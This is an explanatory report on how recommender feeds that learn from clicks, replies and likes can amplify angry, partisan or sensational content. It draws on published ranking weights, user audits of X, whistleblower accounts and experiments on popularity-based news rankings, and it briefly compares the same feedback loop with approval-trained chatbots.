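# How engagement-driven learning pushes recommendation and generative systems toward extreme or sensational content

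## How systems that learn from engagement work

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, accounts or products to show each person, and in what order. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and search engines all use them. Many of these systems learn from engagement, meaning what users do with the items they see, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or continuing to watch. Each recorded action is an engagement signal. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes maximising predicted engagement as one of the industry's most common designs. It traces this design to advertising, since people who stay longer on a platform see more advertisements and leave more data for targeting them.

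Critics of the design argue that it favours whatever provokes a quick reaction, including political extremes and sexual material. There is a related worry about chatbots and other generative models, because companies train many of them on people's approval.

### One video's path through a feed

Suppose someone uploads a forty-second video of two strangers shouting at each other on a train. The platform first checks it against its rules. If the video breaks none of them, it joins a stock that can run to billions of items, far too many to examine closely each time a user opens the app. A cheap first step, candidate generation, therefore picks out a small set that looks plausible for the user in question. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe a short-video platform on which this step reduces billions of items to some hundreds. X, formerly Twitter, gathered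 roughly 1,500 posts per request under the code it published in 2023, about half of them from accounts the user followed, as Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

The system finds many of these candidates by similarity. It gives every user and every item a list of numbers called an embedding, and training moves a user's numbers closer to those of items the user has engaged with. The system then selects the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. The train quarrel is likely to become a candidate for someone if people with similar histories have watched it, or if it resembles videos that person has watched.

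A slower and more accurate model then examines the candidates. X (2026) describes a version that predicts, for every candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions by this user. They include a like, a reply, a repost and a pause to look, and also hostile ones such as blocking or reporting the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

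Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Li and Gao point out that the weights reflect the platform's own judgement of each reaction's value.

The highest-scoring candidates go to the top. A final adjustment keeps the feed varied. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and TikTok (2023) says its feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row from the same creator.

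The user now watches the quarrel to the end and opens the comments. The platform logs both actions and applies a rule to the log to decide whether the recommendation succeeded. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, describes one such rule from a production system. A view counts as effective if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video, whether the user was delighted or disgusted. A video that appeared on screen without an effective view counts as a negative.

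Retraining feeds users' actions back into the model. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, does this for one of its recommendation products. One queue collects users' actions and another collects features, the facts about users and items that the model uses to make predictions. A program pairs the two to produce training examples, and the model learns from these as they arrive. Every few minutes, the system copies the updated numbers for recently active users and items to the machines that serve recommendations. In such a system, the first viewers of the train video can affect who sees it later the same afternoon.

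Continual updating now appears to be ordinary practice. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) treats it as normal for production systems and simulates it by training and testing a model on 47 consecutive slices of logged activity. Kuaishou, another Chinese video company, updates a live-stream advertising system from a stream of request logs and user reactions. That system serves more than 400 million daily users, according to *TAGR* (2026).

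Engineers add a slower feedback loop. They test a change on part of the audience and tend to keep it if the measurements improve. The *X-Rec Technical Report*, for example, reports that two successive launches raised engagement with one category of content by about 4.1% and overall engagement by about 0.01%.

Systems that learn from engagement operate in a feedback loop, in which their output shapes the behaviour they then learn from. Training pushes up a quantity called the reward, which in a feed is usually some form of predicted engagement. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether the user was glad to have seen the video. Platforms can also ask people what they want, known as their stated preferences, but surveys yield far less data than clicks.

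### New videos and new users

A system that always shows the items with the highest predicted scores learns only about those items. If it underestimates a new video, nobody sees the video, and the system gets no data to correct the mistake. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes this problem. Even videos that are shown provide little evidence, because only about 1% of recommendations on the platform in that paper led to a like. At that rate, 300 showings of the train quarrel would yield about three likes.

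Exploration is the usual remedy. The system shows some items of uncertain appeal to learn whether users like them. Su and colleagues tested the effect by dividing both videos and users into two groups, so that boosting new videos in one group would not affect the other. In the treated group, the system reserved some places in the feed for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had collected enough positive reactions, it had to compete without this help. The number of videos that then gained more than 100 further positive reactions within a week was 119% higher than in the control group, and the number that gained more than 1,000 was 58.5% higher.

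Showing items whose appeal is uncertain, known as exploration, often reduces engagement somewhat in the short term, so platforms limit it. The system in *Online Matching* (2023) used at most 2% of user traffic to explore fresh videos. Exploration also makes a single odd recommendation hard to interpret. TikTok, for example, says that it sometimes deliberately shows people videos outside their apparent interests, partly to learn what is popular with a wider audience.

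The system also has little data on new users. Without a history for them, it can do little better than predict that they will behave like the average user, who has responded best to popular items. TikTok invites newcomers to pick interests such as pets or travel, and gives those who decline a general feed of popular videos. It then starts to personalise the feed using their first likes, comments and replays. A researcher who opens a new account will therefore see mostly popular material at first, which may differ from what the system later shows that account.

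### The same cycle in a chatbot

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. To make its answers more welcome, the developer then collects judgements from people, such as paid raters comparing two answers or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. In a common method, these judgements train a second program, a reward model, to predict how much approval an answer would receive. Further training adjusts the language model so that it more often produces answers with high predicted approval. The company releases the new version, people rate its answers, and the cycle can repeat. This process closely resembles the feed's, with answers in place of videos and approval in place of watching. But a recommender can only choose among things other people have made, while a language model writes its own answers,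 so training changes the content directly. The training rounds are also usually much further apart than updates to a fast recommender, which come minutes apart. Some systems combine the two kinds of learning. In *RECAP*, a language model writes profiles of viewers for a video recommender and is rewarded based on logged viewing.

### Drift, amplification and the choice of baseline

Drift is a shift over time in what a system shows or generates toward more extreme, sexual or sensational material. Amplification means that a system shows more of a kind of content than a stated baseline would. A feed may amplify quarrels at a steady rate for years without drifting. It may also drift because creators upload more quarrels, even if the gap between the feed and its baseline stays the same.

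A figure for amplification depends on the baseline used. In a hypothetical example, a user's ranked feed contains 12 sensational videos in every 100, which can be compared with three alternatives.

| Baseline | Sensational videos per 100 | Amplification by the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed: posts from followed accounts, newest first | 8 | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Random draw from everything on the platform | 3 | 4 times (+300%) |
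| The user's own past viewing | 15 | 0.8 times (−20%) |

The feed is identical in all three rows, yet one comparison yields a fourfold increase and another a reduction. All three baselines are valid, but they measure different things. One measures what ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts, another how the feed differs from everything available on the platform, and the third whether the system goes beyond the user's established habits.

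Published studies measure amplification against different baselines. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's ranked feed with its chronological one. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares the share of items with content warnings in users' recommendations with the share in their own histories. In one of its datasets, random selection amplified these items the most, while the personalised recommenders showed a smaller share of them than the users' histories contained. Random selection favours no items, so this result mainly reflects that the users had seen a smaller share of this material than the catalogue held. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) compares the results of its experiment with automated accounts to the range between two baselines. One baseline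 is the rate at which content matching an account's interests appeared before personalisation had visibly begun.

A chronological feed is the most familiar baseline, but it is not neutral. Accounts that post constantly fill more of it, and Moehring and colleagues warn that it rewards spam-like behaviour. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts a topic as amplified when people systematically consume it despite placing little value on it, which avoids comparing feeds. This definition is closer to what troubles many critics, but it is harder to apply because researchers must first find out what people value.

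### Exposure, amplification and change in people

The claim that an algorithm promotes extremism may mean that the system shows extreme content to some users (exposure), that it shows them more of this content than a stated alternative would (amplification), or that it changes what people believe, want or do. A change in what they want is called preference shift.

Exposure, amplification and change in users each need separate evidence, because proof of one does not establish the others. Researchers can establish exposure by counting what appeared on the screen, but to show amplification they need a second count under the alternative feed. To show that a feed changed people, they have to measure the users themselves and compare them with similar users who had a different feed. A person may see a great deal of extreme material because he searched for it, and a feed may double someone's exposure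 without changing his opinions. Even without amplification, a purely chronological feed could change the views of a person who follows persuasive extremists.

In this report, political content is extreme when it lies well outside its society's mainstream, for instance when it endorses violence or denies some group equal rights. Sexual content is extreme when it is markedly more explicit, violent or taboo than most content on the service. Sensational content provokes a strong immediate reaction, such as shock, outrage or arousal, whatever its subject. The quarrel on the train is sensational but not extreme. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist views or to support violence for political ends. Watching an extreme video does not by itself amount to radicalisation.

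Researchers define these categories differently. Li and Gao, who study misinformation, label a post by the credibility of the website it links to, because new posts are ranked before anyone has checked their claims. This method mislabels accurate stories from disreputable sites. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* uses warnings for things like blood and gore, and Moehring and colleagues discuss "borderline" content on Facebook, which comes close to breaking the platform's rules. Percentages from studies that use different labels are not directly comparable, even when both papers use the word "harmful".

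### Ways of studying the question

Researchers have five main sources of evidence. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers use accounts that imitate users to record what the platform recommends. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, language models with assigned political leanings operate the accounts. Donated browsing data show what volunteers viewed, which captures natural behaviour but mixes the user's choices with the system's. A field experiment changes the feeds of real users and compares the outcomes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used one to examine the effects of switching on X's feed algorithm. A simulation models users and ranking on a computer. Li and Gao used one to replay posts from the 2024 American election under scoring rules that X never used. Leaked internal documents show what a company told its own staff. One such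 document, a TikTok engineering report that the company confirmed as authentic, gives growth in daily active users as the primary goal (*What Makes TikTok Tick*).

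## What engagement scores reward

A company may hope for more daily users next year, but its ranking model has to be trained on what people do in the minutes after a post appears. The model predicts immediate actions, such as a like, a reply or a few more seconds of watching, and people take these actions for many reasons. Someone may watch a video of a quarrel on a train to the end because it is funny, or because he fears that someone will get hurt. He may reply to agree or to insult. A disgusting or sexual image can hold his attention for ten seconds before he has decided whether he wants to see it. In each case, the platform logs a view or a reply but doesn't record the feeling behind it.

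In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026), some teenagers described reacting to posts out of concern, disagreement or a wish to support someone, and then receiving more posts like them. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and platforms treat both as a wish for more.

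Many angry posts are about politics. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side got more engagement on both Facebook and Twitter. Their data were correlational, and they could not tell who was reacting or how much the platforms' ranking contributed.

### The weights Twitter published

How much an angry reply helps a post depends on the weight the platform gives to replies. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, when it released much of its recommendation code. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter's formula was a weighted sum of predicted engagement. A like had a weight of 0.5 and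 a reply 13.5, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's holiday photograph and the train quarrel. It predicts a 10% chance that the user will like the photograph and a 0.5% chance that she will reply to it. For the quarrel, the figures are 2% and 3%. Leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

| Post | Likes: weight × probability | Replies: weight × probability | Ranking score |
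|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.0675 | 0.1175 |
| Train quarrel | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.405 | 0.415 |

The quarrel scores about 3.5 times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. With these probabilities, the quarrel ranks above the photograph only when the weight for replies is above 1.6. The quarrel's audience will not necessarily be 3.5 times as large. Narayanan points out that a post's reach also depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them.

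The formula also had negative weights. *X just open sourced its algorithm* (2026) gives a weight of roughly −369 for a predicted report to the moderators. In the example, the photograph would rank above the quarrel if the chance of the user reporting the quarrel were at least about 8 in 10,000. This penalty protects users from posts they find intolerable, but it does little about posts that annoy them just enough to reply.

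Narayanan was pleased to find no sign that the formula rewarded posts that made users pause while scrolling. He argued that rewarding pauses would favour trashy material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The newer system that X described in 2026 does predict such pauses, so it may have this problem.

Published weights also go out of date. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported an early reading of the file in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, so a reply would be worth 54 likes. Twitter revised the file soon after the release. It kept the weights apart from the main code because engineers adjust them often. They can do this without releasing new software, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the code on a personal website.

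In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the full ranking code within a week and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the ranking now runs on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. With another release on 15 May, X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the quantities its engineers had devised to describe posts and users. The system thus relies more on patterns in users' past engagement. People at X still choose the weights, and the code alone does not show which ones are in use on a given day.

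### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who drew attention to Twitter's formula, noted that it resembled Meaningful Social Interactions, a formula Facebook had adopted in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to increase exchanges with friends and family and reduce passive viewing. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook also had a commercial motive, since staff had been worried about a fall in comments and original posts.

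The Wall Street Journal reported the point system from those documents in September 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. The emoji reactions included an angry face, so an angry reaction earned a post five times as many points as a like. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected.

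According to an October 2021 Washington Post report, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. The company had already lowered the weight of emoji reactions to four times that of a like in 2018. It lowered the weight again to one and a half times in 2020, and in September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not fall.

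That last result is stronger evidence than the 2019 correlation, because the company changed a weight and observed the effect on the feed. It suggests that the angry reaction had been amplifying this material without doing much to keep people on the site. But outsiders know of the result only through journalists' accounts of company documents and cannot check the analysis. The change also did not address anger in comments, which is harder to discount because a system has to interpret the words first.

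### What insiders at Meta and TikTok described in 2026

Besides setting weights, a platform decides how much to limit the reach of borderline posts that score well. Platforms often show such posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders who said that TikTok and Facebook's owner, Meta, had taken risks with these limits while competing for attention.

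A Meta engineer said senior managers told him to allow more borderline material in feeds to compete with TikTok, according to a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline. He recalled being told that this was because "the stock price is down". Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers* summarises other claims from the BBC investigation. Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher, said the company launched Instagram Reels, its rival to TikTok, in 2020 without adequate safeguards. He showed the BBC internal research that found more bullying, hate speech and incitement to violence on Reels than elsewhere on the platform. Another former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 people to growing Reels but refused its safety teams two specialists in content harmful to children and ten staff to work on elections.

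Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, called the algorithm a "black box" and said engineers relied on the safety teams to remove harmful posts. He began to see borderline content more often as the company refined the system week by week. A member of TikTok's safety staff said his team had orders to put complaints from politicians ahead of some reports about children at risk.

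Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain and pointed to its spending on safety and its special accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said its moderation did not put political content ahead of safety.

These accounts are useful evidence of what managers knew and how they set priorities, but weaker evidence of amplification. Reels and the rest of Instagram differ in their users, videos and comments as well as in their ranking, so a higher rate of abuse on Reels cannot be attributed to the score alone. Measuring the score's effect requires comparing two rankings for the same person.

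### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made that comparison without Twitter's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and a separate request to Twitter fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their usual feed. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar ones. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side.

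The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers normally vary from tweet to tweet or person to person. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Outcome, compared with the chronological feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
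| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets chosen by the ranking and 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. With the ranked tweets, readers felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry.

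Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to those in the chronological feed overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets somewhat less than the chronological ones. For political tweets, this counts against the explanation that a ranked feed is angrier simply because people enjoy the angrier posts from the accounts they follow.

Asking people what they want can produce a feed that is calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted, out of the roughly twenty he or she had seen. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between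 this feed and Twitter's.

The alternative feed was drawn from only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and few of the twenty may have been polite tweets from opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because years of ranked recommendations had influenced whom people followed. The audit captured single moments, so it cannot show whether such a feed changes political attitudes in the long run.

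### Values and replies on X

A later study looked at users' broader values rather than whether they wanted to see a given tweet. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's nineteen basic values, which include tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected posts from each person's ranked feed and from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

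The researchers estimated how the values expressed in a post from a followed account affected its chance of appearing in the ranked feed. Respect for rules, the security of society and tradition raised that chance the most, while caring, dependability and concern for all people lowered it. The researchers then compared this order of values with each participant's own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched, −1 that one reversed the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

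| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People of both parties followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking then shifted the selection away from those values, more so for Democrats. The correlation across all participants was weak but clearly negative (−0.150). A second round of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037), so it is unclear whether the ranking works against Republicans' values at all.

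Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the pattern. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, whereas Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X may have weighted them heavily. With the 2023 weights, replies at that rate would add an average of 0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92 per interaction to posts' scores, while the remaining interactions would add 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47 if all of them were likes. (Some were reposts, which counted for more, so the real gap would be smaller.) A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore train the system to show her more of them.

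The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. The researchers observed people's feeds without changing anyone's replies or the weight that X gave them, and they say an experiment is needed. Their engagement data covered 961 interactions by 149 people. If the 6.8% is a share of those interactions, the findings on replies are based on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The ratio of 27 to 1 comes from Twitter's 2023 file and may no longer have applied in autumn 2024.

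The gap between the parties could also have other explanations. X may carry more right-wing material, as Epstein told 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The values that gained most, such as tradition and respect for rules, are also ones that conservatives tend to rank highly, so a ranking that favoured them for every user would suit Republicans better regardless of what Democrats replied to. Stanford HAI's publicity described users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

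X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He acknowledged that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into angry reactions. A month earlier, the company had therefore given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost on posts by friends, and he said that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

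If the holiday photograph in the earlier example came from a friend, such a boost would raise its reply term from 0.0675 to 1.0125 and its total to 1.0625, well above the quarrel's 0.415. But Bier gave no data and did not say how X had counted ragebait, so the size of the improvement is unverified. His account does support the researchers on one important point, because he had helped run the product and blamed angry replies for the content people saw.

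### Does behaviour show what people really want?

Platforms have a serious defence of learning from behaviour. Economists call the wants they infer from people's choices revealed preferences, and they have traditionally trusted these more than survey answers. A survey answer commits respondents to nothing, and they may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who says in a survey that he wants careful reporting, then spends the evening on celebrity feuds, may be describing the person he would like to be. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Even in the audit by Milli and colleagues, users said they liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall.

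Survey answers can also reflect more than personal taste. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed should put first, but their ideal was partly based on what they thought other people ought to see. A platform that ranked a person's feed by such answers would be acting partly on that person's opinions about society.

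Even so, the defence does not justify any particular set of weights. Following an account, liking a post and replying to one are all behaviour, but in the data from Epstein and colleagues they suggested different preferences. The behaviour alone does not show which of these actions reflects what a user wants, so whoever sets the weights has to decide. Deliberately following an account also has much less influence than it once did on what people see. Posts from friends and followed accounts make up only 7% of what people see on Instagram and 17% on Facebook, according to *The Missing Link* (2026). The article adds that clicks cannot express a preference for qualities readers cannot see, such as whether anyone checked the facts.

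In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting ranking had no correlation with the engagement-based ranking. This shows that the two methods would select different posts, but it doesn't show which selection people would be happier with after a month.

People's behaviour over a longer period gives some support to the surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. Facebook's experience fits this, since removing the angry reaction as a signal of strong engagement did not reduce people's activity. A quick reply and a decision to return next month are both revealed preferences, but a system that learns mainly from quick replies may serve the longer-term preference badly.

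Surveys cannot simply replace clicks, because they yield so few answers. A platform has to predict the missing answers, partly from the same record of clicks and replies.

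## How ranking by popularity feeds on itself

People click items near the top of a list more often than items further down. If a system treats those clicks as a sign of popularity and moves the items up, a small early lead can sustain itself.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback loop using a simple ranked list of ten news articles about the same event. Users arrive one after another, click on one article each, and may then like or share it. The system adds points for these actions and re-sorts the list before the next user arrives. Because it makes no predictions and is far simpler than the feeds of X or TikTok, it is possible to see what each part of the process contributes.

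### From a click to a higher place

Every article and user has one of five political positions, from −2 (extreme left) through 0 (centre) to 2 (extreme right). The researchers based each article's position on its publisher's rating by the news-comparison site Ground News. They grouped outlets rated "left" with those rated "far left" at one end of the scale, and outlets rated "right" with those rated "far right" at the other. An ordinary partisan newspaper can therefore count as extreme even if it doesn't endorse violence or deny anyone's rights.

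An article's chance of getting a click depends on its place in the list and on the user's politics. The attention it draws from its place is:

R(r) = β^(N − r)

Here N is the number of articles, r is the article's place (1 is the top), and β is the position bias. With β = 1, place makes no difference. With β = 1.09, each article draws 9% more attention than the one just below it. The user's politics enter through C(s, u), the baseline probability that a user with position u chooses an article with position s. The two combine as follows:

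P(user u clicks article n) = R(rₙ) × C(sₙ, u) ÷ [sum of R(rₘ) × C(sₘ, u) over all articles m]

To estimate these quantities, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 Americans in May and June 2025. Each participant saw four lists in random order, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants stated their position, clicked one article, and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

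The estimated position bias was 1.09, so the first of ten articles draws about 2.2 times as much attention as the last (1.09⁹). People with extreme positions chose articles matching their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists did so about twice as often. After clicking, about 50% of participants on the extreme left and 47% on the extreme right said they would like or share the article, compared with between 30% and 40% of moderates and centrists.

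These differences are modest, and the more active people were not a fixed group of extremists. Participants who called themselves generally moderate quite often took an extreme position on one of the four topics.

The system turns all this into a ranking with a points rule that has two settings. Eta (η) is the bonus for a like or share, and lambda (λ) is the degree of personalisation. Users fall into three groups (left, centre and right), and each group has its own list. A user's actions add the following points to the clicked article:

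| List that receives the points | Click only | Click followed by a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own group | 1 | 1 + η |
| The other two groups | 1 − λ | (1 − λ) × (1 + η) |

With λ = 0, everyone's actions count equally in every group's list, so all users see the same list. With λ = 1, each group's list depends only on that group's actions. But people on the moderate left and the extreme left still share a list, so the more active of them influence what the others see.

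### A worked example

If h is the share of clicks that lead to a like or share, then a click is worth 1 + ηh points on average. Suppose a partisan article and a centrist one have each received 100 clicks from the same group. 50% of clicks on the partisan article lead to a like or share, compared with 35% for the centrist one.

| Bonus (η) | Points for the partisan article | Points for the centrist article | Ratio |
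|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 150 | 135 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 600 | 450 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 5,100 | 3,600 | 1.42 |

The articles tie when there is no bonus, and the next click puts one ahead. A bonus of 100 gives the partisan article a clear lead. A larger bonus would barely increase that lead, because the ratio can never exceed 50 to 35, or 1.43.

The ranking then widens the difference. In the most favourable case for the partisan article, it rises to first place while the centrist one sinks to tenth. If readers find the two equally appealing, the next 200 clicks on them will split about 137 to 63. With η = 100, these clicks add about 7,000 points to the partisan article and 2,300 to the centrist one. The partisan article therefore gains more than twice as many readers and about three times as many points, although the difference in people's readiness to press a button was only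 50% to 35%.

The loop is limited because no article can rise above first place. Once an article reaches first place, its advantage in attention stays at 2.2, however many more points it collects. In the researchers' simulations, average results settled after roughly 200 to 300 users.

The size of the effect also depends on how often people like or share articles. If only 0.5% of clicks on the partisan article and 0.35% of clicks on the other led to a like or share, a bonus of 100 would give the partisan article a lead of just 11%. The participants only reported what they would do on social media, which had no consequences for them, and real users may like and share less often.

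### Twenty-four rankings that changed as people used them

D'Ignazi and colleagues first simulated the loop with the estimated behaviour, running each combination of settings 1,000 times with 250 artificial users. They measured extremism as the average distance of clicked articles from the centre, and polarisation as the gap between the average positions of articles that right-leaning and left-leaning users clicked. Both measures rose steadily as either setting increased.

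On all four topics, personalisation without a bonus produced more polarisation than a bonus without personalisation. It also produced more extremism on immigration and climate change, and about as much on gender policies and vaccination. Left-wing and right-wing clicks offset each other in a shared list, but not in separate ones.

The researchers then ran the loop with 1,534 human participants under two regimes. The neutral regime had one shared list and no bonus (λ = 0, η = 0), while the engagement-driven regime had separate lists and a bonus of 100 (λ = 1, η = 100). Each topic had three independent rankings per regime, for a total of 24, and about 253 people used each ranking.

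Under the engagement-driven system, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Clicks on centrist articles fell by about 15–20%. It is unclear from the source whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Centrist users' choices did not change significantly.

The average place of each type of article in the list shows how the ranking had shifted. Place 1 is the top, and a random order would give every type an average of 5.5.

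| Articles | Neutral regime, all users | Engagement-driven, left users | Engagement-driven, centrist users | Engagement-driven, right users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The neutral regime, which counted only clicks, ranked centrist news far higher than a random order would. Part of what centrist news later lost was therefore an advantage that this first ranking had created. Extreme articles still gained among users on their own side, whether compared with the neutral regime or with a random order. Right-leaning users ended up with extreme-right articles at the top, while left-leaning users still saw moderate-left articles slightly above extreme-left ones.

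This is good evidence of amplification because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two regimes. But they tested personalisation and a large bonus on people only in combination, so the evidence for each setting's separate effect comes from the simulations. The simulations predicted the human results well overall, with a correlation of 0.88 across topics and regimes for both measures. They were less accurate on gender policies, where simulated polarisation responded strongly to the settings but polarisation among the participants did not rise.

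The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. Participants who used the same ranking reacted to the choices of those before them, so their clicks are not independent. Extremism rose on all four topics, and the rise was statistically significant on all but climate change when the researchers tested individual clicks or blocks of 10 to 50 clicks. If each whole ranking counts as one observation, there are only three observations for each topic and regime, too few for a meaningful test.

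Participants also had to choose one political article from each list, while users of a real feed can scroll past politics altogether. D'Ignazi and colleagues suspect the effect could be stronger on real platforms, where people can also comment and react repeatedly, but leave the question open. They measured what people read and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

### The long run in an economic model

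The experiment tested a mechanism that Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio had set out in *Ranking for engagement* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026). Fabrizio Germano and Vicenç Gómez worked on both studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

In the economic model, people want to know some fact about the world, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an impression of it, and impressions become rarer the further they are from the truth. News articles vary in the same way. Before clicking, people can see only whether an article leans toward their side, and most prefer those that do. After clicking, they learn its exact position, and some of them like or share it if it is close to their view.

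Germano and colleagues work out how clicks spread over articles after a very large number of users and repetitions. For an article with position y, the result is:

clicks(y) ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such articles are, and μ(y) is how readily the people who click on them like or share them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The expression in brackets has the same form as the average value of a click in the worked example. When η is zero, clicks depend only on how common the articles are, and most of them go to articles near the truth. As η grows, clicks depend more on likes and shares.

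The derivation assumes, as an approximation, that an article's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity. The researchers checked this with simulations but did not prove it in general.

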